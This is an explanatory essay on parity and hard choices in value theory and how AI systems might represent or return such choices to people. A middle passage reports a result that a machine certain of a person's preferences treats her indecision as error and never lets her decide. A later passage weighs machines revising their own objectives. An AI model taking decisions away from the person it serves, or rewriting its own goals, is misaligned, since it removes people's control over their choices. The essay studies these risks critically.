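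Chang limits step 4 to cases where people can balance one consideration against another. Suppose there is no way to weigh your well-being against mine, so one situation is better than another only if it is better for one of us and worse for neither. If your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 in one situation, and yours is 9 and mine is 10 in the other, the situations are incomparable. Raising your 9 to 10 makes the second situation better, so a small change is enough to make the two comparable. The same is true for the hiring committee that has no way to weigh physics against clarity.

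Step 3 can also fail, because many small changes may together introduce a new kind of value. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the lawyer joins the very rich, which may matter in itself. Chang needs only one chain without such a change, and she thinks the chain of sculptors is one.

### Why one utility function is not enough

No single utility function can represent A, B and A+ as the small improvement argument describes them. Suppose a function u did, so that one option was better than another exactly when its number was higher. Since neither A nor B is better, u(A) = u(B). Since A+ is better than A, u(A+) > u(A). So u(A+) > u(B), which makes A+ better than B and contradicts step 3.

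The proof holds however the numbers are produced, so it applies to a neural network of any size that gives each option one score.

The axiom to give up is completeness. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that if preferences satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, a utility function can still assign a higher number to the preferred gamble whenever there is a preference. But one gamble can also have a higher number than another when the two are incomparable, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether one gamble is preferred.

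In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem with a set of utility functions. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high according to every function in the set. If the functions disagree, neither gamble is better, and the ordering leaves the pair unranked.

For example, suppose that we score each career for security and then for creative freedom, with A = (8, 4), B = (5, 7) and A+ = (8.5, 4.5). If w is the weight on security, a career's total is

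w × security + (1 − w) × freedom.

Suppose also that every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible, and that one career is better than another only if its total is higher at every admissible weight.

| Weight on security | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.3 |

A+ is better than A because its total is always half a point higher. But B beats both legal careers when the weight is 0.3 and loses to both when it is 0.7, so B is neither better nor worse than A or A+. A single utility function can't represent this pattern. If both of A's scores rose by the same amount, that amount would have to be more than 1.2 points for A to become better than B.

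A system that uses a set of functions also needs a rule for choosing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe two. The first keeps every option that no other option beats on all the functions. The second keeps only options that come top on at least one function. The rules can treat compromises differently. Suppose that a career as a music teacher scores (6, 5). It beats A when the weight is 0.3, by 5.3 to 5.2, and beats B when the weight is 0.7, by 5.7 to 5.6. The first rule keeps it because neither A nor B beats it at every weight, but the second removes it because it never comes top.

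Incomplete orderings also create a trap for systems that serve several people. A common principle says that if one outcome is better for someone and not worse for anyone else, it is better overall. Hedden points out that this principle produces cycles when some options are on a par or incommensurable. To see how, let B+ be a slightly improved musical career, (5.5, 7.5), and consider four plans for two sisters:

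| Plan | Older sister | Younger sister |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | B |
| 2 | A | A+ |
| 3 | B+ | A |
| 4 | B | B+ |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 for the older sister and not worse for the younger, so the principle ranks plan 1 higher. For similar reasons, it ranks 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1, which creates a cycle. The solution is to require that the better-ranked plan be at least as good for everyone else, rather than just not worse. The two conditions are equivalent when each person has a single utility function, so a designer could easily carry over the "not worse" version by mistake.

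### Intervals

The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed a simpler model, which gives each option a range of numbers. One option is better than another if its whole range is above the other's. If the ranges overlap, neither option is better, and they are not equally good.

Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, gives two short proofs that Gert's rule is wrong. First, every option is as good as itself, and its range overlaps with itself, so identical ranges must sometimes mean equality. Second, when two options have overlapping ranges, one option's range reaches at least as high as the other's. Under the rule, an improved version of that option must have a range entirely above its old one, and therefore entirely above the other option's range. Even a small improvement to that option would then always make it the better of the two, so the rule can't represent the pattern it was meant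 to explain.

The career example shows the same problem. Across the admissible weights, A ranges from 5.2 to 6.8 and A+ from 5.7 to 7.3. These ranges overlap, so under Gert's rule A+ isn't even better than A.

Chang proves that, given some plausible assumptions, only one interval rule allows parity. Under this rule, one option is better than another if both ends of its range are at least as high and the ranges are not identical. Options with identical ranges are equal, and two options are on a par if one's range extends beyond the other's in both directions. Since B ranges from 5.6 to 6.4, the rule correctly leaves A and B unranked. But it ranks A+ above B, even though B has the higher total when the weight is 0.3. This happens because the ranges give each career's lowest and highest scores but not the weights that produce them.

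Chang has a different objection. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par. A mixture of apple and orange might be better than either of them but not better than pineapple, and the same could hold for the other two mixtures. The interval rule can't represent this, because under it, any three options on a par include two such that anything better than both is also better than the third.

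Three utility functions are enough to represent the juices. Suppose three tasters each have a different favourite, and each gives their favourite 3 and the other two juices 1. If the mixture of apple and orange gets 4 from the tasters who favour apple or orange but only 2 from the one who favours pineapple, it beats both apple and orange on every function but does not beat pineapple. The careers can't show this pattern, because a career that beats another at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 also beats it at every weight in between, so only the scores at those two weights matter.

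### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz interprets the set of orderings as the preferences people may reasonably have. On his account, A is better than B if everyone ought to prefer A. A and B are on a par if it is permissible to prefer A and permissible to prefer B. If each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 represents a reasonable way to weigh security against freedom, the two careers are on a par.

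This account allows 15 possible relations between two options, compared with Chang's four. Someone comparing the options can prefer one, prefer the other, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks them. Each of these can be permissible or not, and at least one must be, which gives 2⁴ − 1 combinations.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, add that options can be more or less close to being ranked. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, perhaps a little easier with Einstein and Schumann, and easy with Einstein and Salieri. The simplest measure is the share of permissible orderings that rank one option above the other. If that share is close to 100%, the first option is "almost better" than the second. In the career example, A beats B across half the range of weights, and A+ beats B across 71% of it.

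These percentages depend on how we measure the range. Instead of using weights, we could ask how many points of freedom one point of security is worth. The same range then runs from 3/7 to 7/3, and A beats B whenever that number is above 1, which is 70% of the range instead of 50%. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some orderings to count for more than others, and choose the amounts to fit the comparative judgements people already accept. They also say the exact figures don't matter. A designer can therefore use their model to organise those judgements, but can't use it to work out how close two options are without them.

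Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. Suppose that there are four options and three permissible orderings:

| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three orderings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3, but all three put 1 above 4. With 101 options built the same way, each option ranks above the one before it in 99% of the orderings, but the first ranks above the last in all of them.

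Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to answer a puzzle from Derek Parfit. He imagined a series of populations, each much larger than the last but with slightly worse lives, so that every step looks like an improvement. The last population is enormous, and its members' lives are barely worth living. If some steps are only almost improvements, the last population can be worse than the first. A machine that replaced its plan whenever it found one that was almost better could likewise end up with a plan that everyone ought to consider worse than the original.

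### Defining parity in terms of "better than"

Chang has tried to explain parity as a difference that has a size but no direction, like the distance between London and Glasgow. Carlson (2007) objects in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* that distance is a property of a pair of places, whereas goodness is a property of each option. He defines parity using only the relation "better than" (≻).

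He first defines a relation that we can read as "only just fails to be better than". Option c stands in this relation to B if c is not better than B, and at least one of these conditions holds:

- everything better than c is also better than B
- c is better than everything that B is better than

A and B are then on a par if neither is better and there is an option c for which one of the following is true:

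- c ≻ A, and c only just fails to be better than B
- c ≻ B, and c only just fails to be better than A
- A ≻ c, and B only just fails to be better than c
- B ≻ c, and A only just fails to be better than c

In the career example, raising both of A's scores by 1.2 gives such an option, (9.2, 5.2). This career is better than A. It ties with B when the weight is 0.3, so it isn't better than B, but any career that beats it at every weight also beats B. A and B are therefore on a par by Carlson's definition.

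The definition is attractive to engineers because a program could apply it to a list of which options are better than which. But Carlson's proof that it picks out the right pairs needs six assumptions, one of which relies on a strengthened version of the chaining argument. He accepts that the definition may fail if that argument fails.

Carlson's definition fails in the case of the hiring committee. The committee's rule is that a better candidate must be at least as good in both respects, so neither Carla (9 for physics, 6 for clarity) nor Beth (6 and 9) is better. Suppose that marks are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and that another applicant has 7 for physics and 0 for clarity. Carla is better than this applicant. Beth is not, because her physics mark is lower, but she is better than everyone this applicant is better than. Carlson's definition therefore puts Carla and Beth on a par. On Chang's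 view they are incomparable, because the committee's rule doesn't allow anyone to balance physics against clarity. The list of who is better than whom doesn't contain enough information to distinguish parity from incomparability.

### Parity or vagueness?

The model of the careers has a similar limitation, because the range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7 is compatible with four different claims:

| Claim about A and B | What the range means |
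|---|---|
| Ignorance | One weight is correct, but nobody knows which |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which weight is correct |
| Incomparability | No weight is correct, and no positive relation holds |
| Parity | No single weight is correct, but the careers are comparable in a fourth way |

The totals are the same in every case, so the model can pass the structure test while leaving the meaning test undecided. The difference between parity and incomparability matters to Chang because she thinks people can justify choosing one option over another only if the options are comparable. In her view, reasons still apply to a choice between careers that are on a par, but not to a choice between incomparable ones.

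The philosopher John Broome argues that such cases are vague. He holds one option fixed, such as the musical career, and imagines a series of legal careers ranging from much worse to much better. Somewhere in the middle, it is unclear how the two careers compare. His argument depends on his "collapsing principle", under which A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A and not false that A is better than B.

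Suppose that in the middle of the zone it is false that either career is better, as Chang believes. If the upper edge of the zone is blurred, there is a legal career there for which "the musical career is better" is false and "the legal career is better" is neither true nor false. But the collapsing principle then makes "the legal career is better" true, which contradicts the assumption that it is neither. So either the zone has sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or it is vague throughout.

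The collapsing principle is controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who have published counterexamples to it. Other defenders of vagueness argue from simplicity. Almost everyone accepts that "better" can be vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need a new relation.

Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that we should expect incommensurability if people may reasonably weigh considerations differently. They also describe an imaginary society where people rank above their descendants and are equal only if they have the same ancestors. First cousins would then rank neither above, below, nor equal to each other, and nothing about this would be vague. The example shows that a comparison can have gaps without being vague, but not that "better" is such a comparison. They add that incommensurability and vagueness can occur together, since the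 limits of 0.3 and 0.7 in the career example could be vague. They also admit that someone who thinks "better" is vague could use their model by treating each ordering as one way of making the word precise.

Elson objects that the chaining argument may be a sorites. His example of a sorites is that someone with £1 is not rich, and an extra pound never makes a person rich, so nobody with a million pounds is rich.

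Chang recognizes this danger and replies that arguments of this form can be sound. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another. She also suggests that "comparable", unlike "rich", doesn't come in degrees, though she isn't sure this settles the matter. Finally, she argues directly that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "better".

Elson answers that even if they are not, "comparable with Mozart" could still have a blurred boundary. Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi definitely comparable, with some unclear cases between them. Step 4 would then seem convincing for the same reason that the claim about one extra pound does. If the boundary is sharp, step 4 amounts to denying that it exists. Chang would then have to defend that step directly, and the chain would add nothing to her argument.

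The point about a blurred boundary is more damaging. Every valid argument needs premises that its opponents will reject, so Chang could accept the point about a sharp boundary and rely on how plausible step 4 seems. But if vagueness can explain why step 4 seems plausible, that plausibility is weak evidence for it. Elson says he has not shown that parity is false, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites.

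An engineer can see the problem with a single score without settling this dispute, because there is a correct score to find only if the first of the four claims, ignorance, is true.

### What forced choices do to the data

The data used to train a reward model often hide such cases, because annotators usually have to pick one of two responses. Benavoli and his co-authors work out what happens when a person has to choose between options that neither of her two utility functions can settle alone. They assume that she combines the two functions with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. If the average weight is t, the chance that she picks x over y is approximately

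P = Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which x scores higher than y on the two functions, τ measures how much her weight varies, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The more the two functions disagree about a pair, the less consistent her answers become.

Suppose that her weight on security averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that it is nearly always between 0.3 and 0.7. She then picks A over B 50% of the time and A+ over B about 80% of the time. She always picks A+ over A. To fit the first two results, the Bradley–Terry model has to give A and B the same score and A+ a score about 1.4 points higher. It then predicts that she will pick A+ over A only about 80% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results, so a developer who asked about each pair many times could detect the problem. With one answer per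 pair, her choices would look like a preference with some mistakes.

This matters for what the paper calls the AI assistance game, in which a machine tries to do what a person wants, learns her wishes from her choices, and can act, do nothing or let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the machine is certain about her utilities and models her as prone to random errors, letting her decide is never its best option. It calculates that she will sometimes pick a worse option than the one it would choose. A person with no preference between two options can therefore lose control of the decision, because the machine wrongly treats her indecision as error.

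If she can say that neither option is better, and the machine learns both of her utility functions, this result no longer holds for a rational person. No alternative is then better than letting her decide under both functions. This doesn't guarantee that the machine will let her decide, because another action may also meet this condition.

The paper's description of current alignment methods as "flawed from the start" is too strong. Its result about losing control applies to a machine that is certain about what the person wants, and the paper shows that a machine with some uncertainty may defer even to someone who makes mistakes. The paper also assumes random weights, although it says that other ways of choosing produce similar effects. In one respect, the problem could be worse than the model suggests. If a person always settled such cases by picking the shorter response, her answers would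 be perfectly consistent, and the data would record a preference for short responses that she doesn't have.

The obvious remedy is to let people keep both options. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices among 60 options, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

However, people may keep both options because they are equally good, because the difference is too small to notice, or because neither is better for some other reason. A developer could use small improvements to tell these cases apart. If the options are equally good, a noticeable improvement to one should make the person choose it. If the person can't detect differences below a certain size, one noticeable improvement may not be enough, but two to the same option always will be. For example, if she notices only differences of more than one point, two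 improvements of more than one point each will put the improved option more than one point ahead, even if it started a full point behind.

In the career example, two half-point improvements raise A to (9, 5), which still ranks below B when the weight is 0.3. If she notices each improvement and still can't choose, she isn't just failing to see small differences. The test can't show whether the careers are on a par, incomparable or vaguely ranked, but it identifies a pair that the developer shouldn't force her to rank.

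## The Parity Model: an attempt to build hard choices into AI

Someone who can't rank two careers, even after one is noticeably improved, has no preference between them for a machine to learn. Most systems would rank them anyway. Chang is now working with engineers on software that would recognise such a choice and return it to the person making it. Their design, the Parity Model, combines parity with Chang's account of what people do when options are on a par.

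According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, Chang leads the team with Nick Hawes, who directs the Oxford Robotics Institute. The other members include the logician and philosopher Kit Fine, the engineering researcher Luigi Bonassi, Sian Gooding of DeepMind and an engineer from Dyson. A British government programme for research on AI safety funds the project. The programme chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000 for 12 months of work, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes says that more and more people use AI to help with life-changing decisions, although nobody designed these systems to reflect their users' values.

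### Evaluative inputs

Chang thinks current AI design contains two mistakes about value. She explained them in a February 2025 talk, which Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

One mistake is to replace a value with something that isn't evaluative. For example, a school might want to hire the best teacher, and the developer of its hiring system might have it look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of the current staff. The system may mark people down merely because they come from a different background. Chang believes such proxies are bound to fail across a wide range of circumstances. She wants systems to work mostly with evaluative facts, such as how clearly someone explains a difficult idea. She also thinks these systems would have to be small, each specialising in a distinct kind of normative problem.

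In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), Laitinen and Sahlgren give several reasons to distrust simple proxies. A tenth car is worth much less to its owner than the first. A machine with one part missing may be worthless. A big flea is still a much smaller animal than a small elephant. In each case, the distance between two descriptions is a poor guide to the difference in what we are evaluating.

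These examples don't show that proxies must fail. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that two things with exactly the same descriptive features, in the same situation, have the same value. So some function, however irregular, maps full descriptions to values, and a neural network might learn to approximate it well. Someone or something also has to supply the evaluative inputs. The hiring committee would have to watch every applicant teach to do so, and a model that estimated them from the application letters would be relying on proxies again.

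### A fourth answer

The other mistake is to leave out parity, which limits a system to three answers when it compares Beth with Carla. The Parity Model adds a fourth, that the choice is hard.

The project's main example is recruitment. A rules-based program applies the employer's criteria and flags any hard choice for the hiring committee. The members work out which values matter most in that case. Their answer determines who is appointed and changes the algorithm for later appointments.

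A simpler design would have the machine choose at random. Chang rejects this in *Human in the Loop!* (2024), a book chapter that sets out her proposal for AI. She says that when people face uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong to choose at random, but in a hard choice something about them always does. She therefore thinks a machine facing a hard choice should wait for a person to decide.

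Her claim about uncertainty is too broad. A coin toss is reasonable between two sealed boxes, but not if there is a 90% chance that Carla is the better teacher. Her claim about hard choices is also difficult to accept for small ones. Many people who can't rank two desserts would be happy to toss a coin, and a system that consulted them about every dessert would soon annoy them.

### Commit or drift

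On Chang's theory, people settle a hard choice by committing or by drifting. The facts about the options give a person reasons, but when the options are on a par, these reasons don't determine which one to choose. She can then commit to one option, and this act of will gives her a new reason to choose it. Cheng reports Chang's example of choosing a partner. If she commits to Harry, she makes him the best person to spend her life with. If she drifts into the relationship, she still chooses Harry intentionally, but he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

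This is why Chang thinks a prediction can't replace a commitment. Suppose a machine could predict with perfect accuracy that someone would commit to a legal career. If it enrolled her in law school before she committed, she would not yet have the extra reason, and the musical career would still be on a par with the legal one.

In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang explained why this does harm even though neither career is worse. She compared such a machine to parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular person. These may be good choices, but a child who always follows them becomes the person her parents wanted and gives up some of her agency. This argument is convincing for careers and marriages, but less convincing when a hospital allocates livers, because that choice isn't part of anyone's deciding who to be.

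### What one commitment changes

The team does not appear to have published the mathematics of this step, but the career example shows one way it could work. The legal career, A, scores 8 for security and 4 for freedom, and the musical career, B, scores 5 and 7. At first, every weight on security from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible. A wins at some of these weights and B at others, so the system reports a hard choice. When the person commits to security, the system narrows the range to 0.55–0.7, where A wins at every weight.

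Suppose she also needs a summer job. C is office work, which scores 7 for security and 3 for freedom, and D is freelance work, which scores 4 for security and 5.5 for freedom.

| Weight on security | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (admissible only before the commitment) | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Before the commitment, the summer jobs were a hard choice too. Afterwards, C ranks first at every admissible weight, so the system recommends it without asking. This saves her time, since each commitment can settle many later choices. But she was thinking about her whole career when she committed to security, and may not have meant the commitment to apply to a summer job.

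The order of the questions can also matter. Suppose she leans towards security when she thinks about careers and towards freedom when she thinks about summer jobs. If the system asks about careers first, she commits to A and gets C. If it asks about summer jobs first, she commits to D, and the range might narrow to 0.3–0.45. B then beats A at every weight in that range, so she becomes a musician. A designer could reduce this path dependence by having the system ask how far each commitment extends before applying it to other choices.

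Her answer doesn't determine the new range either. A and B tie at a weight of 0.5, so choosing A rules out only the weights up to 0.5. Someone has to decide that her commitment is strong enough to raise the lower limit to 0.55. With that limit, A also beats a version of B that scores 0.2 more for both security and freedom, while with a limit of 0.5, choosing between A and that version of B would still be a hard choice.

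Laitinen and Sahlgren warn that a commitment can create new hard choices. Someone who has committed to one option over another may later have to compare the chosen option with an improved version of the rejected one. How the designer represents the commitment determines whether it creates hard choices or just leaves some unsettled. A commitment represented as a narrower range of weights can't create new hard choices, because an option that wins at every weight in the wider range also wins at every weight in the narrower one.

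But narrowing the weights may be the wrong way to represent commitment. Someone who commits to Harry makes him more valuable to her, but she needn't start to prefer other men who resemble him. A designer could represent this by leaving the weights alone and adding 1.5 points to A's total. A then beats B, while the summer jobs remain a hard choice. This version does create new hard choices. An exceptional musical career, with 7.5 for security and 8 for freedom, beat A at every weight before the addition. Now it loses by 7.65 to 8.3 when security has a weight of 0.7, but still wins when that weight is 0.3.

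Chang describes committing as putting yourself behind a feature of an option. Narrowing the weights is a natural way to represent a commitment to a feature like security, but adding points is better if the feature is something only Harry has.

### Commitment or discovery?

A system that learns preferences from behaviour might do the same arithmetic as the first version. It could start with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for her true weight, then rule out the weights below 0.5 when she chooses A. This interpretation treats her choice as evidence of a weight she had all along. On Chang's account, she had no such weight, and her commitment changed what she values without any change in the facts she knows.

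The two interpretations can differ on whether her choices were mistakes. Suppose she took freelance work over office work five years ago, when the two jobs had the same scores as D and C. If her weight never changes, at least one of her choices was a mistake, because D beats C only when the weight is below about 0.45. If she has since committed to security, both choices can be right.

They also differ about drifting. If she slips into a legal career without committing to it, the range should stay at 0.3–0.7, and the system should ask her again next time. A system that narrowed the range after every choice would treat drift as commitment. To avoid this, it needs information about whether she committed as well as what she chose, and she may not know whether she did. People sometimes realise only years later that they never committed to a career. This makes the input test hard for the Parity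 Model to pass, even if the model's structure is right.

### What exists so far

Chang has published her theory of parity and commitment in academic journals and her proposal for AI in the 2024 chapter. Public information about the software comes mainly from official descriptions and talks. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models. It says the team is also prototyping an app, based on a large language model, in which users describe a choice they face. The app is supposed to determine whether the choice is hard, explain the values at stake and prompt the user to make a commitment that would settle it.

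The latest public update is the ANU School of Philosophy's notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, for a lecture by Chang in August 2026. It reports ongoing progress on both rules-based and language-model systems. None of these descriptions includes an algorithm, a dataset or a test result, and the team doesn't seem to have released a paper or any code. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the software flags the right cases, how often it interrupts people, or whether it helps them choose better.

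Chang told Cherwell that the architecture of current models needs a fundamental and expensive change. The recruitment program and the app sound more modest, since a developer could probably build either around existing technology.

Chang is also involved in a separate, early-stage military project to develop personal algorithms that help senior American and British commanders recognise hard choices in war games and operations. Bryce Goodman, Chief Innovation Officer at the US Department of Defense, leads the project. He has argued that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices.

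### A hard limit on AI?

Goodman (2021) notes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces success to a single number. Since no such function can represent options on a par, he concludes that we should reject Sutton's reward hypothesis for hard choices. He also rejects the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine learn a person's reward function by observing her, because in a hard choice she may have no settled preference to observe until she chooses.

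Goodman supports this with psychological research showing that people often form preferences only when asked. Different ways of asking the same question can produce different answers. He takes such inconsistency as a sign of agency. Sometimes it may be, but a person who picks one bet and then puts a higher price on the other may simply be confused.

The limit he describes applies to systems with a single score. A system with a set of utility functions can represent the pattern of comparisons that parity produces, so his argument doesn't rule out machines that recognise hard choices. His argument is more persuasive about who should resolve such choices.

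Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. He cites a survey that found more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness, and a proof that several of the conditions behind them usually conflict. He infers that some of these definitions are on a par, so only people can commit to one, and a machine can then apply it. But two standards can conflict without being on a par, since a school might have to choose between them and still have much stronger reasons for one. To support his conclusion, Goodman would need to show that neither standard is better and that slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other.

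### Who has the authority to commit?

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that a machine can't commit in Chang's sense. They compare a commitment to a promise or a decision made at a meeting, each of which creates new reasons only if the right people make it. A robot can select an option, but it has no authority to create new reasons by doing so.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also don't think an AI's designers can do this on its behalf. If a designer programs a delivery robot always to prefer one route over another, the robot no longer treats the choice as hard. The designer may also have settled something that wasn't theirs to settle. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare this to building a faulty voting machine, which is a use of power but doesn't give anyone the right to decide the election.

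Users are in a better position, because they have authority over their own choices. But Laitinen and Sahlgren say that if a robot acts independently, its choices aren't the user's. For the user to settle a particular hard choice, the robot would have to stop and phone her. This requirement seems too strict, since people can commit to policies in advance. A user could commit to security and tell the system to apply that priority while she is away. The system would then need to contact her only about choices that her policy leaves open.

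A hiring committee is a harder case because Chang's theory of commitment is about one person. Dobbe and colleagues, who apply hard choices to groups, emphasise debate and the struggle for power over the outcome. If two members commit to physics and the third to clarity, it isn't obvious that the committee has committed to anything. The committee could fill the job by voting, but the pupils and applicants wouldn't have a vote. The public descriptions of the Parity Model don't say what the algorithm should learn from a divided committee.

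### Recognising a hard choice

A machine has to identify a hard choice before it can return it to anyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren think parity makes this especially difficult because it isn't transitive. In the career example, A is on a par with B, and B with A+, but A+ is better than A. They infer that developers would need new and very complex datasets that record how each pair of options compares.

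Representing parity with sets of utility functions reduces this problem. Sixty careers form 1,770 pairs, but two scores for each career and a range of weights are enough to work out how every pair compares. The difficulty also arises outside Chang's theory, because anyone who accepts the three judgements about A, B and A+ has a relation that isn't transitive, whether they call it parity, incomparability or vagueness.

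In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) makes a more general objection, which he calls the Identification Problem. He uses "hard choice" for any choice between incommensurable options. He argues that current AI agents can't identify such choices because they optimise, and neither of the two standard ways to optimise several objectives distinguishes incommensurable options from others.

One way to combine several criteria is scalarisation. A self-driving car might add up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress and take the path with the best total. This always produces a winner or a tie. Engineers usually adjust the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims that the result distributes risk in the morally correct way.

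The other way is to calculate the Pareto front, which contains every option that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang's example is a study of rules for allocating donated livers. Wider sharing gives sicker patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, identified those on the front, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

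A Pareto front can contain incommensurable options, but it can also contain options that are equally good, or one option that is far better than another. Suppose a third career scores 7.9 for security and 9 for freedom. The legal career stays on the front because it scores a tenth of a point higher on security, yet the third career has a higher total at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Similarly, a shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or may find them incommensurable. Both baskets are on the front in either case.

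Wang considers other signals that a machine might use to recognize a hard choice. A model might give two options equal probability because they are incommensurable, but it could also be uncertain or indifferent. A language model can say that a choice is hard and explain why, but Wang thinks it is only playing the role of someone who decides, since it has no objectives of its own at stake. That distinction matters less for an app that only advises people, because the app could be useful if it correctly flagged hard choices.

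A developer could train a model on people's reports that a choice is hard, but Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. The small improvement test is one way to avoid this problem.

### A jury of reward models

Wang suggests a solution based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that there can be several permissible ways to rank the same options, which they compare to the members of a jury. Wang's agent would contain several reward models, each with slightly different weights. If all of them give the same option the highest score, the agent prefers it. If all of them give a tie, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice.

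With models at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the agent gives the right answers about A, B and A+. The method still uses Pareto comparison, but on each career's total under each permissible weighting instead of its separate scores for security and freedom. Wang's objection therefore applies to the usual choice of objectives, and the mathematics can represent hard choices.

The result depends on the range of weights. If the models use weights of 0.45 and 0.55, A and B are still a hard choice, but A+ beats B in both models, so an improvement of half a point is now enough to settle the choice. The method does not determine which range is right. A developer might take the weights from annotators who disagree, but the system could then classify disagreement caused by ignorance or carelessness as a hard choice.

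Wang didn't build or test the ensemble, and he accepts that it would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model. He also doubts that a person should always take over when the ensemble finds a hard choice. A car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Hiring is a better setting for the Parity Model, since a committee can usually take another day to decide.

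### Do language models pass a small improvement test?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested how language models respond when one of two options improves. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most desirable. A model chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If its preferences are coherent, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

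Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these comparisons rose up the ladder without a reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on did best, at 80.1%. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They therefore usually recognised the improvements but didn't consistently take them into account when comparing a statement with other options.

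The models had to answer A or B, so this isn't a small improvement test for parity. A model with no preference between them would still have to pick one, and its arbitrary picks could show up as incoherence. Some of the reversals might therefore come from hard choices.

The study can't show how many hard choices the models faced. Ajayi and colleagues note that models usually picked the same option nearly every time, but this may not reflect firm preferences, because they used a setting that makes a model's answers almost deterministic. Even an arbitrary pick would tend to repeat. Coherence was lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom, where we might expect hard choices, but there was only one ladder for religion and three for personal freedom. Adding "neither" as a third answer would bring the experiment much closer to testing for hard choices.

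### Could a machine resolve a hard choice itself?

Wang thinks a machine that could identify hard choices would still face a Resolution Problem. To resolve a hard choice, in his sense, an agent has to develop a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. Tossing a coin doesn't count, and neither does switching back to a single reward model. People can resolve hard choices by reconsidering their ends. Some AI systems modify their own reward models, but under learning rules that people wrote for their own purposes. Wang takes it as a fact that no current system can change its objectives as autonomously as people do.

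The missing ability is hard to specify. A machine could select a weight of 0.6 at random and apply it to every later choice. From the outside, this would look much like a commitment to security. Wang would say that the machine hadn't deliberated, and Laitinen and Sahlgren would say that it had no authority to create a reason. If they are right, a better algorithm for updating weights would not be enough to supply the missing ability.

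In Chang's design, people resolve hard choices, so the machine doesn't need to be able to. Wang objects that her chapter doesn't specify which kind of AI it is about or explain why machines must recognise hard choices, when we have long used ordinary software that can't. He also says it is a mistake to define hard choices by the reasons people have and then apply that definition to machines, which don't respond to reasons.

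The Oxford project partly answers Wang. Neither of the two kinds of system it names has to respond to reasons, since the machine only has to detect a pattern and the person supplies the commitment. His question about ordinary software is harder to answer, because a mortgage program that can't recognise hard choices has the same defect as a modern AI agent. Wang suggests that the defect matters more now because AI systems do more kinds of work with less supervision.

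Wang sees some reason to let machines resolve hard choices themselves when nobody has time to step in and a coin toss seems inappropriate. Doing so might also make machines easier to hold accountable, if they can be accountable at all. But a machine that can revise its own objectives may do so in ways nobody wants, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to keep some decisions about values for themselves. Wang doesn't say which reasons are stronger.

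## Decision theory for people whose values will change

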